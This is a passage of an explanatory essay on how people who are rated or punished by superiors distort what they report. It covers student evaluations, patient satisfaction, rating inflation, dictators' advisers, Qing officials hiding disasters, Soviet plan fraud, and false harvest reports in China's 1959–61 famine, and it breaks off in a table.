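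Instructors whose students did well in the final exam also helped them in the next course. But among instructors with the same effect on exam scores, those who gave higher course grades had students who did worse in the next course. The harm was greater in history and political science than in science and mathematics, even though later courses in history and political science depend less on earlier ones. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades mislead students about how hard they need to work.

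They then looked up the instructors on RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate both overall quality and difficulty. Students of highly rated instructors did worse in the next course. But among instructors rated equally difficult, students of the more highly rated ones did better. Students therefore seem able to recognise good teaching, but they mark it down for being hard work. Difficulty had about four times as much effect on later results as the overall rating. Only 321 of the 686 instructors had profiles, with an average of 13 opinions each from students who chose to comment, so these ratings are rougher than a university's own.

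None of these studies shows that a teacher pandered. An inexperienced instructor who teaches to the exam may sincerely believe this is good teaching. But if a university keeps the instructors students like, it can fill its classrooms with people who teach this way even if nobody changes how they teach. At Texas Tech, instructors on short contracts were 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs for each standard deviation higher their ratings were. Their effects on students' later grades and earnings made no clear difference to whether they kept their jobs.

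### Satisfied patients

In medicine, the benefit can be even harder for the rater to see. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed 51,946 American adults in a national survey. Patients rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The study compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

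The next year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent 8.8% more on care, including 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of visiting an emergency department were 8% lower, a borderline result. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of almost four years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

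One explanation is that satisfied patients get more tests and treatments they don't need, some of which harm them. Another is that sicker patients may depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. But when Fenton and colleagues left out people who had three or more chronic diseases and described their health as poor, the extra risk rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. Still, the physician Brenda Sirovich, in a response quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, worried that the difference in deaths was so much larger than the differences in care that might have caused it.

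Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, repeated the analysis with 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within the two-year survey period. The table compares the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Odds of death, most satisfied relative to least | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
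| Age, sex, income and similar | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| The above and self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| The above and smoking, number of illnesses and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

Satisfied patients were more likely to die only when the researchers compared them with people who reported equally good health. The way people answer surveys may explain this. Someone who rates everything generously will give high scores both to her doctors and to her own health. If she and a harsher critic both call their health good, she is probably the sicker of the two. Adjusting for self-reported health could therefore link satisfaction to death even if treatment played no part. This wouldn't explain why the link appeared only in women, and Jerant and colleagues suspect that something about the most satisfied women themselves is responsible.

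The evidence that satisfied patients die sooner because of their care is therefore weak. The link between satisfaction and spending could also have other explanations, since people who like their doctors may go to them more readily.

In hospitals, by contrast, high patient ratings often go with lower spending and fewer readmissions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites research by Thomas Tsai and colleagues on major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at highly rated hospitals, after adjusting for patients' risks. Much of the saving came from care after discharge and fewer readmissions. According to the review *Elements of patient satisfaction*, patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were also less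 likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

Patients can tell whether anyone explained how to care for their wound, and that explanation may well keep them out of hospital. They are much less able to judge whether they needed a scan. The studies on both points are correlational, but together they suggest that patient satisfaction is a better guide to communication than to the choice of treatment.

### Do ratings change what doctors order?

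Patients often ask for services of little or no medical benefit. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors frequently agree to these requests, and that patients are then more satisfied. They also cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced imaging for acute low back pain. A doctor who expects a scan to be useless and orders it to protect her score is pandering, but records of orders don't show what she expected.

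Jerant and colleagues warn that doctors may agree to requests for opioids to keep their scores high. The higher drug spending among satisfied patients in Fenton's study is consistent with this, but the spending data don't show which drugs were unnecessary or whether ratings influenced any prescription.

Doctors can sometimes practice good medicine and still get good ratings. In other studies that Fenton and colleagues cite, patients whose doctors addressed the worry behind a request could stay satisfied without getting what they had asked for. But this takes longer, so a clinic that rewards satisfaction while cutting appointment times makes unnecessary scans more tempting.

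### When everyone gets five stars

Customers of online labour platforms can often judge the work soon after they receive it, but their standards can fall over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain some of this, as poor sellers leave and platforms improve. But an earlier version of the paper, Filippas and Horton's *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in the labour market they studied most closely to raters lowering their standards.

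Raters don't want to hurt the person they are rating, and how much a score hurts depends on what other people get. Suppose three workers deserve 3, 4 and 5 stars, an average of 4. If customers are reluctant to give anyone a below-average score, the first worker's score rises to 4 and the average becomes 4.33. Now 4 stars is below average, so the first two workers both get 5. All three have perfect scores although nobody's work has improved, and new customers can't use the scores to tell them apart.

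The same compression spoils supervisors' ratings, though here the rater may never meet the worker. The platform in *Reputation in the Long-Run* introduced a new feedback system. Customers were candid while their feedback was private, but scores started to inflate when the platform began to make it public. So customers could recognise disappointing work but became less willing to report it when doing so could harm the worker. Filippas and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid, because ratings discipline sellers only if bad ratings harm them.

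### Correcting ratings with later results

Private feedback helps when raters know the truth but are too kind to publish it, but it wouldn't help with the calculus student, who doesn't yet know how well the course has prepared her. A university could instead ask about difficulty separately and compare instructors whom students find equally demanding. That would reduce the penalty for assigning hard work, although an instructor who knew about the adjustment might make his course pointlessly hard.

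Measuring later results addresses the problem more directly, but individual instructors' effects are small and students' marks vary for many other reasons. In Carrell and West's data, instructors' effects on later marks have a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where students' marks have a standard deviation of 1. The average instructor taught about seven classes of 20, or 140 students. If each student had a mark from one later course, chance alone would move their average by about 0.085. Holmström's employers would therefore give the instructor's measured effect only about a quarter of the weight and the average for all instructors the rest. He would need 400 students for his measured effect to get half the weight. Results from several later courses and adjustments for students' ability would reduce that number, but a university would still need years of records to judge one instructor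 fairly.

Later results can also come too late to use. Warnick and colleagues simulated a policy in which Texas Tech decided which short-contract instructors to keep based on how they affected students' later earnings, instead of on student ratings. They estimated that the policy would raise students' average earnings by 2.7%. But they measured earnings six years after students entered college, too late for the university to use in these decisions, so they present the policy as a benchmark.

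The estimated gain is probably also too large. By the study's figures, 20 engineering courses with independent effects would produce nearly twice the total variance in earnings that it found among engineering students.

Grades in the next required course arrive much sooner than earnings, and a university already has them. They are too noisy to judge most instructors individually, but a university can pool them across many instructors to check whether its rating form favours those whose teaching helps students in later courses. If it doesn't, a dean can still use the form to find out whose lectures students can't follow, since students are in a good position to judge that.

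## What do subordinates tell a ruler who can punish them?

The Soviet authorities executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because its findings were unsatisfactory, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*. Whoever ran the next census knew it was safer to report numbers that would satisfy the authorities.

### When punishment makes people lie

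Employees often agree with a boss even when he can only withhold a promotion. A ruler who can imprison or kill his subordinates could in principle use that power to make them honest, but the effect depends on what he punishes.

Suppose the harvest has failed in a governor's province. The ruler punishes bad news with a penalty of 2 and a lie he discovers with a penalty of 10. If the ruler has a 30% chance of discovering a lie, hiding the failure carries an average penalty of 3, which is worse than the 2 for reporting it, so the governor reports it. He would hide it if that chance were below 20%. Doubling both penalties wouldn't change this, because only their ratio matters. If the ruler kills governors for bad harvests as well as for lies, he has no harsher penalty left for lying, and the governor will hide the failure unless discovery is certain.

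The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a related problem, the dictator's dilemma, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he learns from their expressions of support. Suppose 70% of his courtiers are loyal and all of them say so. If 80% of the others would admit their doubts, 76% of all courtiers profess loyalty, and 92% of those are loyal. If fear leaves only 5% of the others willing to admit their doubts, 98.5% profess loyalty, but only 71% of those are loyal, so the ruler learns almost nothing. Wintrobe argued that dictators therefore also buy loyalty, by paying supporters more than they could get elsewhere.

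Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how a ruler who can punish dissent can be taken by surprise. When people hide their real opinions, which Kuran calls preference falsification, they also hide them from each other. Suppose all ten of a ruler's ministers think his war is a mistake. One will say so whatever the others do. Each of the other nine will speak only after a certain number of ministers have: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ruler hears one critic. If one of the ministers who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, he speaks too, which is enough for the next minister, and soon all ten are openly against the war. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

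### Why insecure rulers choose mediocre advisers

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* shows why a ruler may not want an able adviser, or vizier, even if he hopes one would tell him what frightened courtiers won't. In their model, a competent vizier is better at judging many things, including whether a plot against the ruler will succeed. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

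In a simplified version, plotters need the vizier's help, and even with it only 30% of plots are strong enough to succeed. The vizier gains 1 from joining a successful plot and loses 2 from joining a failed one, so he joins only if he thinks success is at least two-thirds likely. An able vizier judges a plot's strength correctly 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%. When a plot looks strong, the able vizier puts its chance of success at 79% and joins. The mediocre one puts it at only 39%, because his judgement is less reliable, and stays loyal.

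If a plot forms, the ruler therefore has a 27% chance of losing his throne with an able vizier and no chance with a mediocre one. Suppose an able vizier would make the throne worth 10% more by governing better. The ruler should then hire him only if the chance of a plot is below about 34%, and otherwise choose the mediocre one.

The ruler could instead pay the able vizier more, as Wintrobe's dictators do. If the post became worth an extra 0.4, the vizier would gain only 0.6 from a successful plot and lose 2.4 from a failed one. He would then need to be 80% sure of success before plotting, so he would stay loyal.

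The trade-off gets worse if the ruler expects to die when he falls. If dying is as bad for him as the throne is good, he should hire the able vizier only when the chance of a plot is below about 18%. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes the ruler's fall less likely but gives him more to lose, so he puts more weight on loyalty. They have in mind disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

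*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) gives a different reason for rulers to prefer mediocre subordinates. The next ruler may well keep an able treasurer but would probably replace a mediocre one, so the mediocre treasurer has more reason to protect the current ruler.

Daniel Mattingly's *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024) tested a related prediction on more than 10,000 appointments in China's army. Leaders favoured loyal officers when they faced threats at home and competent ones when the threat came from abroad. This fits the idea that insecurity makes rulers give up competence, but it doesn't show that able officers are dangerous because they judge plots better, which is the distinctive part of the vizier model. Sonin himself called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful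 for a rough idea of how things work but often not for precise forecasts.

### The emperor's locked boxes

Some rulers have tried to overcome their officials' fear by letting them report privately. In the 1720s, China's Yongzheng Emperor expanded a system in which officials sent him messages in locked boxes that only he and the sender had keys to. Several senior officials in each province knew the same facts, so he could expect them to compete to tell him.

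Miao, Noe and Yan (2024), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, compared officials' confidential reports from 1723 to 1909 with local chronicles, which independent scholars mostly wrote without central censorship. The chronicles record 6,898 cases of a county suffering a flood, drought, epidemic or similar disaster. Officials had orders to report every disaster, but they reported only 3,123 of these cases, or 45%.

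Officials had good reason to keep quiet even about an earthquake. Their promotion depended heavily on the emperor's impression of them, and people believed official wrongdoing could cause natural disasters. News of a flood might also make the emperor ask what had happened to the money for the dykes. But three officials in each province wrote more than 80% of the disaster reports, and if one of them told the emperor, the others faced punishment. Why didn't they inform on each other?

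In Miao and colleagues' model, two officials serve together for two years and then move to new colleagues. Suppose each gets 10 in a year when the emperor hears of no disaster. If both report a disaster, each gets 5. If only one reports it, he gets 7 and his colleague gets nothing. If both hide it and the emperor finds out anyway, neither gets anything. When the emperor has a 20% chance of finding out, each official gets 8 on average if both hide the disaster, but 7 if he alone reports it, so they hide it. When the chance is 40%, hiding it gets each of them 6 on average, and an official who cared only about this year would report it.

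But he also has to work with his colleague next year, and with others after that. If word gets out that he informed, nobody will risk hiding anything with him again. The table shows how high the chance of discovery can be before officials start reporting, if disasters happen in 60% of years and an official has an 80% chance of staying in service after each posting:

| Chance that an informer's name leaks to future colleagues | Limit in their first year together | Limit in their second year |
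|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30% |
| 15% | 46% | 39% |
| 25% | 50% | 45% |

(The paper labels the last case as a 50% leak, but its formulas give these figures for 25%.) A leak helps officials deceive the emperor, and they deceive him more when they expect to stay together longer.

The records broadly fit this account:

| Circumstance | Change in the share of disasters concealed |
|---|---|
| A confidant of the emperor held a senior post in the province | +27 points |
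| Only two senior officials shared the information | +12 points |
| The minister Heshen read reports before the emperor did | +10 points |
| Each further year until the officials' next assessment | +2.5 points |
| An anti-corruption campaign was under way | −9 points |
| A senior official was within five years of death or serious illness | −9 points |

The first row gives rulers a reason to be wary of relying on loyal appointees. Miao and colleagues suggest that the emperor forgave his confidants more easily, and that these confidants could retaliate more severely against anyone who exposed them. In one case of retaliation, local authorities murdered Li Yuchang, a candidate for county magistrate, as he prepared to report a hidden disaster and his superiors' embezzlement.

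Concealment fell by 20% where more of the emperor's travelling inspectors were at work. This agrees with the governor's calculation.

Miao and colleagues found the reports by searching for words such as "flood" and "drought", so they would have counted a disaster as concealed if its report used other words or was lost from the archives. The estimated effect of the years left until an assessment is barely distinguishable from zero. Other events during Heshen's dominance and the anti-corruption campaigns could also have affected reporting. The officials probably knew about the disasters, because they were no less likely to report those far from the provincial capital.

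Hidden disasters were 3 percentage points more likely than reported ones to coincide with famine, and local uprisings were also more common. Bad government in the same places may explain some of this, but an emperor also couldn't send grain after a flood he hadn't heard about.

### Meeting the Soviet plan on paper

Soviet planners set output targets for factories and farms and judged managers by whether they met them. According to Harrison's *Forging Success* (2009), a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the target lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary, and occasionally as much as 200%.

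Doing much better than the target was unwise, because planners would expect the same next time. Suppose a factory that can normally make 104% of its target could make 110% in an unusually good year. If the director reports 110%, that may become next year's target, and he will then miss it and lose his bonus. He does better to report 101% and hide the rest for a bad month. Harrison found the percentage of the plan claimed in 16 cases of false reporting. No claim was below 100%, and the median was 100.9%.

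A factory's customers would notice if goods didn't arrive, so a director who exaggerated his output usually needed their help. He often also needed the help of the local officials who were supposed to supervise him, whose careers depended on the same targets. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August target, which it didn't meet until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44% short of that month's target. The local party leadership knew this and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October he reported 100.3% of the target. Moscow then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, and the scheme probably came to light because workers grumbled that they hadn't earned the prize.

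Later schemes involved goods that never existed. In 1960, officials in one Ukrainian district gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes to be delivered the following spring, and the state paid 680,000 rubles for them. In spring the farms had no potatoes, so they "bought back" the missing crop at the shop price for 1.4 million rubles. On paper the farms had met their target and the state had sold potatoes at a profit, but the towns waiting for the potatoes got none and the farms had lost 720,000 rubles.

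Inspections did not prevent false reports when the inspectors wanted the same result as the people they were inspecting. At the end of 1960, Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 unfinished apartment blocks as complete. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

Moscow probably detected little of this fraud. In a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories, the party's control commission confirmed only 88 cases between 1943 and 1962, and a crackdown that began in 1946 added 160 trials. The frauds for which Harrison has figures averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases, so smaller ones must have been far more common.

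Harrison estimates that the true number of minor frauds was at least a hundred times the number reported. In one illustrative calculation, the authorities caught a third of major frauds and about one minor fraud in a thousand. That calculation is only a rough guess, because its ratio of minor to major offences comes from surveys in which scientists admitted to misconduct.

Moscow was also reluctant to punish the frauds it found, except during the 1946–47 crackdown, when courts convicted 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted and sentenced four to death. At other times, about four fifths of the party's cases ended with a transfer to another job or something milder. Experienced managers were hard to replace, and sometimes a lie did less harm than an honest attempt to meet an impossible target.

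In the late 1950s, for example, Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan province, made extravagant promises to help Nikita Khrushchev's drive to match American meat consumption. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted the same meat several times, and included future deliveries. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov shot himself. But Harrison points out that if Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more animals, consumers would have suffered more in the long run.

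### The Uzbek cotton affair

*The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (Cucciolla, 2017) describes the best-known Soviet case. In the late 1970s, planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan, and its leaders came to see meeting that target as essential to their political survival. The resulting fraud and corruption involved thousands of officials.

Sharaf Rashidov, who had led the republic's party since 1959, died in 1983, the year investigators began to expose the corruption. His successor, Inamjon Usmankhodzhayev, was at first "hailed as a reformer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told*, but he too promised six million tons. *Up Against the “Mafia”*, in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes how he ordered the head of the republic's government to add 240,000 tons to the harvest figure. Officials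 added nearly a million tons in all that year, about a sixth of the reported total if that total was six million, and embezzled the quarter of a billion rubles that the state paid for the nonexistent tons.

Time's *The Missing Uzbek Billions*, citing *Pravda* and other publications, reports that leading officials embezzled $6.5 billion in the 1970s and early 1980s, but only part of this came from cotton. Both figures may be unreliable. The tonnage appears in an account sympathetic to Telman Gdlian, an investigator who made his name from the case and went on to accuse members of the national leadership. Uzbek leaders, by contrast, later had a motive to play down the fraud. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) describes how they recast the prosecutions as Soviet repression of the Uzbek people, which helped to justify independence.

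No reliable figure exists for how much falsely reported cotton Moscow detected before 1983. Party investigators had caught an Uzbek farm exaggerating its cotton yields as early as 1958, so Moscow had some warning. But leaders whose own plans depended on six million tons had little reason to look closely.

### Checking growth figures from space

Outsiders who doubt a government's economic figures usually can't inspect its farms and factories, but satellites can measure how brightly the country is lit at night. Richer places generally use more light, so Henderson, Storeygard and Weil developed a way to use these measurements to improve estimates of growth in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*.

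Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the same idea to look for exaggeration. Suppose that when lights grow by 10%, official output typically grows by 3% in democracies but 4% in autocracies. The extra growth may be exaggeration. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy that really grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%. After ten years its economy would be 48% larger, but its official figures would show an increase of 69%.

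Night-time light is a poor measure of output. Henderson and colleagues' best estimate for countries with weak statistics gives roughly equal weight to official growth and growth predicted from lights, so a gap between the two can't prove that a particular government exaggerated its growth. Errors matter less in an average over many countries, unless they differ systematically between autocracies and democracies. Crops produce little light, for example, and older satellites couldn't register further growth in city centres that were already very bright. If autocracies grow more in ways that satellites miss, their official figures would look exaggerated even if they were reported honestly.

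*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity couldn't explain the gap. Such checks cover only measured differences. The timing is more persuasive, because the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments had more reason to exaggerate. It is hard to see why the link between real output and street lighting would change before an election.

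Democracies may also overstate their economic growth, though checks and balances may limit the practice. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors applied a similar test to democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% was associated with a later 0.5% increase in support for the incumbent.

The lights also can't show who inflates the figures. Local officials may do it to please the ruler, as Soviet managers did, or the ruler may order the statisticians to do it to impress everyone else. One of Martinez's findings suggests that rulers are responsible for at least some of the exaggeration. The gap grew after countries became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid, when their governments no longer gained from looking poor. Local officials trying to please their superiors would have had little reason to wait until then.

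## How did false harvest reports contribute to China's famine of 1959 to 1961?

In 1958 officials in the Chinese province of Shandong reported a grain harvest of 50 million tons, about four times the actual harvest. China's leader, Mao Zedong, had just launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's economy by gathering peasants into huge communes and moving millions of them into industry. Famine followed from 1959 to 1961. Ó Gráda (2011) reports in *Great Leap into Famine* that specialist demographers put the deaths at between 18 million and 32.5 million, though one historian estimates 45 million. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that false reports like Shandong's kept the central government from recognising the famine for its first two years.

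### Silent critics and record harvests

In 1957 Mao invited people to criticise the Communist Party, then turned on those who did. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that people were labelled rightists mainly for criticising official policy, especially on the state's grain purchases. In 1958 Mao made even Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, confess to being too cautious. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for Mao's policies, rose to the Politburo.

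On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.) The claimed record rose to 5,103 in Hebei by the end of the month, and to 8,585 in Qinghai on 22 September. For rice, it rose from 3,275 in July to 60,437 in September, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. The true average for all grain that year was about 208 jin per mu.

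Soviet managers who cheated usually claimed to have barely met their targets. Chinese officials had no reason to stop at the target, because they were competing to look enthusiastic and a modest claim could look like doubt.

All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 harvest. The table shows five of them and the total for all 22:

| Province | Reported (million tons) | Actual (million tons) | Exaggeration |
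|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154.2% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |
| All 22 | 417 | 186 | 125% |

Jilin's officials may have had less to gain from exaggerating their grain harvests because their province specialised in heavy industry, so they weren't necessarily more honest than officials in other provinces.

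### From report to quota

Until 1957 the state based its grain purchases on a figure for a normal harvest, which it fixed for three years at a time. From 1958 it based purchases on the harvest officials predicted, and it told officials to collect 80% to 90% of any surplus.

Suppose a village of 1,000 people normally harvests 300 tons of grain, sells 75 to the state and keeps 225 kilograms per person. Its leader claims a harvest of 400 tons, a small exaggeration by the standards of 1958. If the state takes 85% of the extra 100 tons, which don't exist, the village owes another 85 tons and keeps only 140 kilograms per person. That is less than the 165 kilograms a year that official scales allowed a city-dweller who did very little physical work. If the actual harvest also falls by 15%, the village keeps only 95 kilograms per person.

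The state couldn't collect all the grain the reports implied. In Shandong, 85% of the invented grain would have been more than two and a half times the real harvest. But state purchases still rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, according to *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019). The harvest fell by about 13% over the same period, so the state's share, before it sold any grain back to peasants, rose from about 24% to about 38%.

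An official who had announced a record harvest couldn't say there was no grain without admitting he had lied. Many officials instead accused peasants of hiding grain, ransacked their homes and denied them rations.

The central government also made plans as if it had grain to spare. It raised net exports from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, and it kept moving farm workers into industry. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the supposed surplus. Mao proposed planting less to rest the soil, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

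The cut in planting is the best evidence that the leaders believed the surplus was real. A government that knows its people are hungry may still export grain to pay for machinery, but it gains nothing by growing less. Planting may also have fallen partly because 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958.

### What grain shipments reveal about who knew

Nobody recorded what each level of government knew, so Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from what each level did with the grain it controlled. The central government decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that had run short, and they could do so without telling the central government. Shipments out of the provinces therefore offer evidence of what the central government knew, and resales to villages offer evidence of what provincial officials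 knew.

The table shows how shipments and resales changed for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell short of its 1955–57 average, after adjusting for population, rainfall and other differences:

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain sold back to its villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 tons | +22 tons |
| 1956 | −29 tons | +26 tons |
| 1958 | −3 tons (not significant) | +13 tons |
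| 1959 | +4 tons (not significant) | +15 tons |
| 1960 | −4 tons (not significant) | +11 tons |
| 1961 | −12 tons | +5 tons |

When floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, the central government let the affected provinces keep more grain. It didn't do this in 1959 and 1960, although provincial officials were already returning grain to the villages that needed it. In 1959, the provinces with higher death rates sent out more grain than the others. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine by 1959, but that the central government began to respond systematically only in 1961.

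The resales are rare evidence in research on pandering because they show what agents knew while they were telling their superiors something else. The conclusion about the central government is less secure because it assumes that leaders who knew about the famine would have sent help. In 1958, the central government also fixed each province's deliveries based on 1957 levels. Those fixed amounts might have kept shipments from responding to bad harvests even if Beijing had been well informed, although the rules made an exception for catastrophes.

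The study is also a preliminary draft, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It puts the rise in state purchases in 1959 at 10% in one place and 14.5% in another, while Kasahara and Li's figures imply 23%. It gives deaths in 1959 as both 4.08 million and "over three million". It reports that resales came to more than 40% of the harvest, which is impossible if the state bought only about 30% of it. The draft's own averages imply about 8%. Its figure for Hunan's true harvest in 1958 is larger than the largest provincial harvest in its summary statistics.

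These slips don't overturn the comparison, but one of its supporting claims is too strong. Fan and colleagues say that resales rose significantly with famine severity in both 1959 and 1960, by every measure. But the 1959 result is not significant when they measure severity by official death rates and control for the strength of party membership. The pattern is clearest when they measure severity by lost harvests.

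### Fear of the next purge

He and Wu tested whether officials lied and took too much grain because they had seen what happened to critics. In county histories, they found the number of people purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign for 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county. They then compared how grain collection and death rates changed during the Great Leap Forward in counties with many victims and counties with few.

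A county at the 75th percentile, with 226 victims, was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person than a county at the 25th percentile, with 55. Its death rate in a typical famine year was about 8% higher, at 28 per thousand instead of 26. Normal death rates were between 10 and 13 per thousand, so the difference equals roughly a seventh of the extra deaths from the famine.

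He and Wu measured exaggeration by collecting 1,888 record yields that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, printed for 865 counties. The county with more purge victims was about 2 percentage points more likely to announce a record in a given year. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so the link between purges and exaggeration is less certain than the link between purges and deaths.

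The findings fit the explanation that the purge taught surviving officials that it was dangerous to question grain policy. It is less likely that the purge worked by replacing doubters with believers, because the victims made up less than 8% of party members in the average county, and counties with more victims did not change their party secretaries more often. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, had no significant relation to grain collection or famine deaths.

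He and Wu found that the result held in counties where a new party secretary had arrived between the purge and the Leap, which makes it less likely that it merely reflects zealous leaders who both purged more people and took more grain. They also used a discontinuity design, comparing counties just on either side of the military border of the civil war that ended in 1949. The Communists had long controlled the counties north of the border and had already purged many opponents there. The party found more "rightists" in 1957 south of the border, where more officials may have served the previous government. The front had shifted back and forth with the fighting, so nearby counties should otherwise have been similar.

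Counties just south of the line had about twice as many victims, and their death rate in 1960 was about 22% higher. He and Wu's combined estimate implies that going from 55 victims to 226 would nearly double the death rate, compared with 8% in their main analysis. (The separate estimates use counties at different distances from the line. Simply dividing one by the other gives an increase of about half.)

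That discrepancy is very large. The border comparison measures the effect of purges only if being on the southern side affected famine deaths in no other way. But southern counties also had later land reform and different officials. He and Wu expect less loyal officials to have collected less grain, which would make the estimate too low. Other differences could have made it too high. The comparison supports the direction of the main result, but the 8% figure is a safer guide to its size.

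### Hope of promotion

Officials may also have taken too much grain to win promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that excess grain collection was about 3% higher under alternates, and that there were about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. By their estimate, rank alone explained nearly 17% of the excess death rate.

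This result is no longer safe to rely on, though later studies often cite it. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including incorrectly calculated indicators and inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. The journal refers readers for details to two 2014 publications, an article by Kung and a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao. The critique's subtitle adds political loyalty to career incentives.

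Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used his own discontinuity design to compare leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in grain collection between them was three times the average gap between full and alternate members, as one would expect if the leaders closest to promotion tried hardest to earn it. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a few leaders can have been near the line, and one or two unusual provinces could account for much of the gap. Kung also co-wrote the original study, so his reanalysis is weaker support than an independent one would be.

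There is better evidence that officials filed false harvest reports out of fear than out of ambition, but the two motives are hard to separate because an official who had watched Pan fall and Ke rise could have learned the same lesson from either.

### Could honest reports have led to famine too?

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have lied. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that after the state's purchases in 1959, the countryside still had 2,329 calories of food per person per day, nearly three times what they consider necessary to prevent deaths, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Surprisingly, more people died in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

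One explanation is that the state set grain quotas in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose planners expect 400 kilograms per person from a fertile province and 250 from a poor one, and set quotas that would leave each with 220. Both harvests then fall 15% short. The fertile province harvests 340, owes 180 and keeps 160. The poor one harvests about 213, owes 30 and keeps 183. The fertile province is left with less food per person, even though its officials reported truthfully.

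Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths. Their calorie figures may be too high. Ó Gráda warns that if the official harvest figures are still exaggerated and refer to unhusked grain, planners had much less room for error.

Fan and colleagues reply that quotas were not always so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its purchases in Hubei from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent in 0.45 million tons. Kasahara and Li, who use county data, also find that purchases responded less to actual harvests during the Leap than in other years. Exports did less harm in counties near railways or with more party members. Provincial officials could perhaps verify a shortage more easily there, which suggests that better information saved lives.

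Kasahara and Li also estimate how many fewer excess deaths there would have been in 1960 if one thing at a time had stayed the same in 1959 as in 1957:

| What stays at its 1957 level | Reduction in excess deaths |
|---|---|
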